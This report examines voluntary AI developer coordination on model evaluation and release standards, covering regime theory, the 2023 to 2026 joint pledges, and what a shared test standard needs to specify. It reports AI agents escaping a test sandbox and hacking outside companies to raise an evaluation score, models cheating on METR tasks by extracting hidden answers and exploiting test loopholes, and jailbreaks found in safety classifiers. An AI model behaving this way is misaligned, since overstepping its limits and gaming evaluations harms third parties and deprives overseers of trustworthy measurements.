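# Voluntary Coordination Among AI Developers on Evaluation and Release Standards

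## What a voluntary regime among AI developers is

Companies that train the most capable AI models sometimes agree on how to test a new model and what must be true before they release it, although no law requires them to. Political scientists call a lasting arrangement like this a regime, and it is voluntary if members can join and leave without breaking the law. In 2026 the discussion mostly concerns a few American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind.

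In a simple case, two rival developers each have a finished model. Each has tested whether its model can help a novice break into computer networks, and the results are unclear. Another month of testing would probably settle it. Each would take the month if the other did, but a developer that waits alone would lose customers it was counting on to its rival. So both release their models in the same week without resolving the question.

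People inside the companies describe their position in much the same way. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an open letter that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support work on the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

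### Models, tests and release decisions

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, so the boundary moves every few months. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that a standards body pick a set of benchmarks (tests that yield a score), set thresholds on them, and treat any model above the thresholds as "Frontier-class". The body would replace benchmarks as models outgrow them. Models below the thresholds, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

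A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous when a competent person tries to make it. Sometimes the model clearly can. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Other results are inconclusive. In 2025, several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to a passage from the International AI Safety Report 2026 quoted by barnoldlaw (2026). Even a test that finds no dangerous capability is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the same passage, models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

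A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model's dangerous capability from doing harm. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring of what the model produces, logs of its interactions, and requirements that a human approve certain steps. Safeguards need their own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unpublished versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's traffic for dangerous content. The testers found "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing any request so that it gets past the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

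The release decision determines who may use a model, starting when, and with which safeguards. The companies that could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons released them anyway, with extra safeguards. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from the public. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, no model had been withheld this way since OpenAI's much weaker GPT-2, and Anthropic did so because anyone with a credit card could otherwise have used Mythos to attack essentially all the software in the world.

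The decision to use a model inside the company is separate from the decision to release it, and usually comes earlier. Internal deployment means that a developer makes a model available for use within the company. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that this stage can be temporary, as when OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, or permanent, if the company never releases the model. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development, and the model's system card (the document in which a developer publishes its test results) has a section on an alignment assessment carried out before internal deployment. Alignment here means, roughly, whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended.

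The separation matters because a model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them, because they reached their targets without being released. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability.

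A rule for internal use is hard to draft because people define the term differently. Stix and colleagues, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), count a system as internally deployed when only its developer has access to it. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if outsiders can use it too. Under the narrower definition, a duty to monitor internal use would end once the model was publicly released, even though the model might still be writing code for its successor. The broader definition therefore seems a better basis for a shared rule. Legal coverage is also uneven. Pistillo notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, while it remains an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal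 use at all.

### The four parts of a regime

The standard definition of a regime comes from the study of international relations. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines it as a set of implicit or explicit principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which participants' expectations converge in a given area. AI developers' current proposals contain a counterpart to each of these four elements.

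- **Principles** are beliefs about fact, about causation and about what is right. Hassabis supplies all three. He believes that capabilities are outpacing anybody's understanding of them, that a commercial and geopolitical race fuels this, and that caution is the correct response when stakes and uncertainty are both high.
- **Norms** are standards of behaviour, put as rights and obligations. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, states one. The head of Anthropic wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. "Adequate" carries no number.
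- **Rules** tell a company specifically what to do or not do. Under Hassabis' plan, developers would hand a model to the standards body for review up to 30 days before release. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose a stricter rule: each time a model fails a set of danger tests, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers receive notice.
- **Decision-making procedures** are the practices by which members make and carry out collective choices. Hassabis would give this job to the standards body, under a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would write the tests and revise them, perhaps every quarter.

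For Krasner, principles and norms define a regime, and members can change its rules and procedures without changing the regime itself. If AI developers cut the review window from 30 days to 20, the regime would stay the same. If they gave up the idea that an outsider should see the model before the public does, they would have a different regime, or none. If companies keep their stated commitments but no longer follow them as closely, Krasner would say that the regime has weakened.

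He also distinguishes a regime from an agreement. If A and B settle by telephone that both will wait until March, they have made a one-off deal. A regime begins to form once each expects the other to handle later models the same way and accepts some disadvantage now because of that expectation. The political economist Susan Strange doubts this distinction. Krasner reports her objection that arrangements called regimes are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceived interests shift, so the label hides the forces that determine how the parties behave. Her objection deserves attention in an industry where the leading company can change within a season.

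Krasner was writing about states, which have no government above them. Companies are subject to governments that can turn their rules into law or forbid them to agree on rules at all, so the theory applies to them only as an analogy.

### What sits close to a regime

A statute binds a company whether or not it consents, but it may contain the same requirements as a voluntary regime. Hassabis, for example, wants developers to submit models for assessment voluntarily at first, and later to be required by law to pass the same assessment before they can deploy in the American market.

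A technical standard specifies how to do something. For example, it might specify how to run RE-Bench, a test that compares AI agents with human experts on research-engineering problems, so that different laboratories' scores are comparable. The standard does not oblige anyone to run the test or to hold back a model that scores too high, but a regime can adopt the standard and add those obligations.

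One company's safety framework (its published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards) lacks the collective element because the company wrote it and can rewrite it alone. Many companies have such frameworks, but few jurisdictions have begun to put comparable requirements into law, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. In Amodei's plan, Anthropic committed by itself to admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access like an employee's), but common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress need the other companies to take part. Still, Krasner's definition allows for implicit rules, so a dozen separate frameworks could become a regime if each company came to rely on the others keeping theirs.

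In a government-brokered pledge, officials convene companies to sign a set of commitments, as in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. A pledge can state norms and even rules, but whether it amounts to a regime depends on what happens when two signatories read a clause differently or a new kind of model makes the text obsolete. If nobody is responsible for settling such questions, the signatories' shared expectations will soon diverge.

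A voluntary regime can resemble a cartel, which is also an agreement among rivals that no law compels. Cartel members restrict output or fix prices to raise their profits, and a joint delay of new products can look the same from outside. In CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He says the real dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. A safety purpose doesn't rule this out, because one agreement can make models safer and also shut out competitors. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

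The body Gomez was referring to is the closest thing to an organised regime now planned. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. Hassabis had proposed federal oversight, but the companies now plan to go ahead without it and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

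### How voluntary is voluntary?

If a company signs a pledge because legislators have signalled that they will otherwise pass a statute, the pledge is still voluntary in the legal sense, since the company can leave without breaking the law. But the threat keeps the company in, and the pledge will probably last about as long as the threat does. Hassabis' plan includes some of this pressure, since a developer that stays out of the voluntary phase can expect a compulsory one. A pledge stops being voluntary, whatever it is called, when the state can already punish a refusal, for example by withholding a licence, because the company is then obeying the government. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules and does not accept voluntary industry standards as a substitute.

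A regime is also harder to classify as voluntary when customers and insurers put pressure on companies to stay. If every large bank bought AI only from members of the standards body, or no insurer would cover a developer outside it, a company could legally leave but would be ruined if it did. Milder pressure of this kind already exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recounts asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward, and that he sometimes sees a similar dynamic among customers. Amodei is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible.

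It seems best to use "voluntary" to mean only that developers are legally free to leave, and to consider separately how much they would lose by leaving, which can range from nothing to their whole business. A large potential loss makes the regime stable, but it also gives great power to whoever controls admission, and that power should worry a company like Cohere.

### Agreeing on a rule and keeping to it

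Developers who want a regime have two problems to solve, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

Coordination is the problem of agreeing on the same rule. Developer A might count its month of testing from the end of training, while developer B counts from the day outside testers get access. Either start date works if both use it, but if they use different ones, neither can tell whether the other has waited the full month. Each may push for the date that suits it better, and the negotiation can be long. But once they agree, neither gains much by counting differently, so a published convention may be enough.

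Cooperation is the problem of getting each company to follow the rule when it would gain by breaking it. Suppose the companies have agreed to test for an extra month, and on day 20 a large customer offers its contract to whoever ships first. To prevent an early release, somebody has to be able to notice it, and the company has to expect to lose something by it. A convention does not help here. Keohane's *After Hegemony* distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each party's selfish policy happens to serve the others anyway. If A would have tested for the extra month to protect its own reputation, the fact that it did so is no evidence that the regime works.

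As described, A and B each prefer to wait if the other waits. This matches the "Trust" case in a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in which both sides would rather pause but each fears being the only one to do so. Reliable proof that B is still testing would be enough to get A to wait. Axios calls the real companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, a harsher problem in which each company does better by releasing early whatever the other does. In that case, proof that B is waiting would only make A more tempted to release early. Public statements can't show which description is right, because a company that meant to cheat would also say it was willing to wait if everyone else did. According to Krasner's survey of the theory, no regime is possible if the companies, or their governments, care only about the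 gap between themselves and their rivals.

A regime can go wrong in several ways after it starts. Members may defect, openly breaking the rule or leaving because they gain more that way than by staying. They may also act opportunistically, such as by advertising their membership while secretly skipping or gaming the tests. Even when every member keeps its promises, the regime can have unintended effects. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that publicly reports a large shift of computing power to internal use may lead its competitors to speed up their own internal AI research.

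## The joint pledges of 2023 to 2026

Between July 2023 and November 2026, the leading American AI developers entered into five main joint arrangements on safety. The US government offered them a sixth, which a company joins by cooperating with officials rather than signing anything. A company that wants to rely on its rivals' promises needs to know, for each arrangement, who signed, what the signatories have to test, what could stop a release, who checks, and what happens to a company that breaks its commitments.

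### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, Cohere and IBM, and Apple followed in July 2024. Some of the commitments, such as the one on marking AI-generated images so that people can recognise them, have little to do with releases. The important one for release standards is on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model, or try to get it to do harm, to find out what it is capable of. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders do this, with particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools, a model's ability to copy itself, and social harms such as discrimination. They also promised to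 publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run.

The signatories did not promise any particular response to a bad test result. If a signatory's red team found that a new model was good at helping novices make a biological weapon, the company could report this, release the model the same day, and still have kept its promise on testing. The promises about particular models also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released. The commitments listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the existing models, so a second model as strong as GPT-4 needed no red-teaming.

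The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments still come up in policy debates. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counted developers' adoption of White House voluntary commitments among the existing building blocks of an American safety framework.

Another of the eight commitments was to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a member-funded non-profit. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members must develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to their safety. The Forum works on best practices, supports research and talks to governments. Companies could use it to draft common rules, but membership doesn't commit them to any specific test, or to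 holding back a model that does badly on one.

The Forum's most concrete joint undertaking came in March 2025, when its member companies signed an information-sharing agreement. According to the Forum, the agreement covers vulnerabilities in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse or attack the models, and capabilities of concern. If Anthropic's staff found a way of phrasing requests that got past their own filters, for example, the same phrasing might well work on Google's model, and the agreement gives them a way to warn Google. It is meant to make sharing easier, but Google would still decide how to respond.

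### Seoul, May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, and later additions brought the number to 20. Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also signed. The later signatories included Nvidia and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI.

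Each company promised to assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. The company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, and none of the other five arrangements contains a similar promise.

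For example, a company might decide that a model must not give a novice meaningful help in producing a known pathogen. Tests then indicate that its new model does. The company adds filters and later improves them, but its testers get past them both times. Under its pledge, the company must then keep the model off the market, whatever its rivals are doing.

The weakness of the Seoul commitments is that each company makes nearly every judgement itself. It sets the threshold, chooses the tests, and decides whether the filters are good enough. The commitments limit this a little by saying that a company should get input on its thresholds from trusted outsiders, including its home government as appropriate, and should explain how it arrived at them. Still, two signatories could measure the same ability in their models, and one could withhold its model while the other released, and both would honour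 the commitments. A rival deciding whether to wait needs to know the other company's threshold, and the commitments helped by asking every signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

Outside checking is optional. Signatories should consider results from outside evaluators and governments as appropriate, and should explain how outsiders are involved, if they are. Companies can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

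### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It instructs federal agencies, so no developer signed it, but it belongs with the pledges because it set up a way for developers to agree to a pre-release review. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days to build two things.

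One was a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework for dealing with models above the threshold. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and their early access is meant partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

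The period of up to 30 days ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may get it the next day or weeks later. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that hands over its model two days early fits the framework as well as one that hands it over 30 days early. The length was negotiated. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

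A bad result doesn't block a model's release, because the order's section on frontier models gives no authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The government gets early knowledge, and perhaps time to repair its own systems before attackers have the same model. The framework covers only cyber risks, so a model that was very good at designing toxins but posed no cyber threat would fall below the threshold.

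The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, objects to how much the NSA director controls. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order also contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, as assessors because they don't depend on money from the developers. The agencies would keep the final decision.

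The secrecy also makes it harder for companies to coordinate. If OpenAI can't tell whether Google's latest model was above the threshold, or whether Google submitted it, OpenAI can't use the review as a reason to wait. There is still a case for keeping the cyber test classified, because developers could more easily train their models on a published one.

Officials worked out the details with the companies over the summer. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the talks covered benchmarks, timelines, and who would get access to new models inside and outside the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House on August 4. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the resulting rulebook private and that smaller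 AI laboratories were unhappy about it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page Accord at the White House. Its name comes from an order Trump gave the same day for federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

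The companies agreed to four layers of control. The wording is available in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and in substance each company promised to do the following:

1. **Internal controls.** Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, during training as well as deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
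2. **An internal team.** Give a team inside the company the power to make sure that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Appoint an independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the work, receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

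The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want their planned standards authority to do similar work.

Most of this concerns how a company organises itself, but in the clause on hacking the company promises a result. If its agents break into another firm's servers, it has broken that promise, however well organised it was. The victim might notice the break-in, so this is the only part of the Accord whose breach outsiders could discover without the company's help. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and attacked Hugging Face, which would have been a clear breach if the Accord had existed then.

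The external audit is harder to assess. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. A company that already works with outside evaluators, as OpenAI does, could presumably appoint one of them. If six auditors used six different methods and all gave good reports, nobody could tell from the reports which company was the most careful. None of the four points obliges a company to publish its auditor's findings, and the Accord calls for less to be published than the 2023 commitments did.

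The Accord is neither a law nor backed by one. The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it "morally binding" and mentioned the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but they would be enforcing existing law. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was a start and that more would follow.

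Federal legislation did not look close in the autumn of 2026. Duball reports that Trump still opposed it and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete. So when the companies signed the Accord, the threat of a federal statute put little pressure on them to keep to it.

The Accord had no timetable at first. On December 3, 2026, officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates, which the White House announced in a statement that CNA (2026) reported:

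- **By December 31, 2026,** the companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor. They are also to announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls that keep models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways.
- **By January 31, 2027,** they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet by the same day to review the company's compliance with the Accord.

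The White House named SpaceX among the companies at the meeting, where the September reports had named xAI. Both are Musk's companies.

The dates make it easier to check whether companies have kept their promises, such as having an auditor by New Year's Day. They don't change the Accord's legal status, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) excerpts a Semafor report that still calls it "nonbinding". The promise on the board committee is the weakest, since a company that aims for a January meeting but holds it in April has arguably done what it said. The order of the steps is also a little odd. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts immediately may have no settled standards to audit against. This could make sense if the auditors are supposed to help write the standards,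 but they would then be less independent when judging whether companies meet them.

### The Paris call of November 2026

Six weeks after the Accord, French President Emmanuel Macron held a video call with about 50 political leaders, researchers and company heads (dpa-AFX, *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*). The call resulted in a declaration dated November 9, which his office published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

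The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society signatories. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed the governments of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is only on the Canadian list. The declaration is open to new signatories.

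Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are missing from both lists. Each had signed the White House Accord in September, so OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies to have signed both pledges. Amazon and all the Chinese developers are also absent. The Canadian technology outlet BetaKit notes that neither the American nor the Chinese government had signed, although dpa-AFX reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the call. No official representative of the European Union appeared on the list of participants.

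A short part of the declaration covers the developers' own duties. They commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to building mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, including during training and internal use. They will also support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and as appropriate and consistent with existing arrangements. Given these qualifications, a company satisfied with its present arrangements has not clearly promised to change anything.

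The duty to be able to shut a model down is more definite, and it applies both before and after release. But the declaration doesn't specify when a company must use its shutdown mechanism, so a developer could build a working one and still leave the model running during an incident.

Governments and companies together made several broader promises. They pledged to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse in cyberattacks and weapons as well as loss of control, and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Doing so would fix a problem with the Accord by letting outsiders compare one company's results with another's. The language on incidents is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents but do not promise to share it.

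They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that the competent national authorities set or recognise, so the requirements vary by country. Where a national authority has a demanding standard for release, the declaration repeats it. In the United States, the June order created no mandatory permit for developers, so at the federal level the clause adds little to what OpenAI or Anthropic must do before a release.

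The declaration is non-binding and specifies no penalty for ignoring it. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology-law centre at the University of Ottawa, says he doesn't object to anything in the statement, but that it will not work without regulators to follow it up.

### The six arrangements compared

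| Arrangement | Who signed | What must be tested | What may stop a release | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Models stronger than any then released, for biological, chemical, cyber and other risks | Nothing specified | The company's red team and outside testers | Nothing specified |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023; information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; later Amazon and Meta | No set tests; members develop best practices | Nothing specified | No outside checker; members share warnings | No penalty announced |
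| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Severe risks, before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | A risk above the company's own threshold that safeguards cannot reduce | The company; outsiders as appropriate | Nothing specified |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No signatories; developers may take part | Cyber capabilities, on classified tests | Nothing; no permit required | The NSA director, consulting other officials | No penalty for staying out |
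| White House Accord, September 2026 | Trump; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Capabilities and alignment, and whether the controls work | Nothing specified, though the company must fix problems | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | No enforcement mechanism |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the list of November 10 | No set tests; signatories are to develop a common framework | Only what national standards require | Independent evaluators where appropriate; national authorities | No penalty |

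As the last column shows, none of the six attempts over more than three years attached a stated consequence to breaking the promise. Companies may still keep their word because they fear for their reputation, expect regulation if they don't, or think the precautions are sensible. But a rival deciding whether to delay its own model has to guess how strong those motives are.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are stricter about stopping a release than any later pledge, even though models had become much more dangerous by 2026. One explanation is that the drafters in 2026 were reacting to models that did damage inside or around the laboratory, so they wrote about monitoring, access and shutdown. A less flattering one is that the companies agreed to what they were already planning to do. The texts are consistent with both. All six companies in the Accord also signed the Seoul commitments, and nothing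 in the Accord releases them from those commitments, so on paper the strongest joint commitment about withholding a model still applies to them.

Outside checks have become more prominent, but they do not always test the same thing. Red-teamers working under the 2023 commitments test whether a model is dangerous, while auditors working under the Accord test whether a company's controls work as intended. A company whose monitoring detects attempted hacking, as designed, can pass that audit even if its model gives useful advice on nerve agents to anyone who asks. A release standard would need both kinds of check, and the Accord clearly provides only the second.

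The membership is a problem for anyone who wants a common rule on releases. Neither the Accord nor the Paris call has a Chinese signatory. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed joint safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, but these don't bind any American company. The leading American companies are also split between the two 2026 texts, with Google on the Accord's list and Microsoft on the Paris call's. OpenAI and Anthropic could promise each other an extra month of testing under either text, but Google would be bound only by the Accord, which doesn't include the extra month.

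Krasner divides a regime into principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures. The pledges contain many principles and norms, but few rules and even fewer decision-making procedures. For example, if Meta and Anthropic disagreed about whether an evaluator paid by the company it evaluates counts as independent, the Accord has no one to decide. The companies would have to debate it at one of their meetings.

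## What a shared evaluation and release standard has to specify

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic promise each other not to release a model that is too good at hacking. For the promise to mean the same thing to both, they need to agree on the answers to at least eight questions. The answers below are invented examples, but two companies that applied them to the same model should get roughly the same result.

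| Question | A definite answer |
|---|---|
| Which risk? | A person with no hacking experience breaks into a company's network |
| Which tasks? | 40 simulated break-ins, the same for every developer and secret until the test |
| How hard do testers try to draw out the ability? | Filters off, standard hacking tools, ten attempts per task, five million tokens per attempt |
| What counts as success? | Reaching the target machine; exploiting a bug in the test counts as failure, and testers report it separately |
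| Where is the threshold? | Success on 20 of the 40 tasks |
| What safeguards does the company owe above it? | Filters that hold up against 200 hours of attack by outside testers |
| When does the test take place? | Before staff start using the model, and again before release |
| Who decides whether the model passed? | A panel that includes nobody from either company |

(A token is a word or a piece of one, and a token limit caps how much the model can read and write.)

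Companies already agree on the outline of a safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how its members' frameworks generally combine thresholds, tests and safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, drew on its review of the common elements of such policies to write its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written as if by an imaginary developer. Some of the template's sections are placeholders, so two developers could adopt it and still end up with different rules.

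The details vary a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* states that current evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to establish what 12 companies' frameworks commit them to.

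### What counts as success

METR (2026) tried in June to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and got three very different answers. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the task length, in the time a person would need, at which the model would succeed half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns that a model with an 11-hour horizon does not necessarily work for 11 hours.

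The trouble was that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

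| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which are the informative ones for a model this capable. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

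If a standard had required extra safeguards above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the threshold under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to favour the standard method, and its rivals to favour another. So developers have to choose the scoring rule before anybody sees a result. They also have to agree on what counts as cheating, who checks for it, and how the task instructions are worded, because METR believes the wording can change how often a model cheats.

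METR's standard method of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring software engineering skill, since a model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. It makes less sense for a cyber standard, because breaking into the hidden part of a test is a kind of hacking. Counting that as failure could lower a model's danger score because the model hacked something. Testers could avoid this by reporting cheating as a separate result.

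The rule would also affect some developers much more than others. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often models exploit loopholes to score well, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. If those rates carried over to a capability test, counting cheating as failure would barely change GPT-6.2 Astra's score but could greatly reduce Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

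### How hard the testers try

A harness is the software around a model that presents the task, passes on the model's actions and determines what the model can remember. The harness clearly affects results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for anything dangerous, but the harness would also affect results on a test of hacking agents.

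ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, the best score was 99.9%. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

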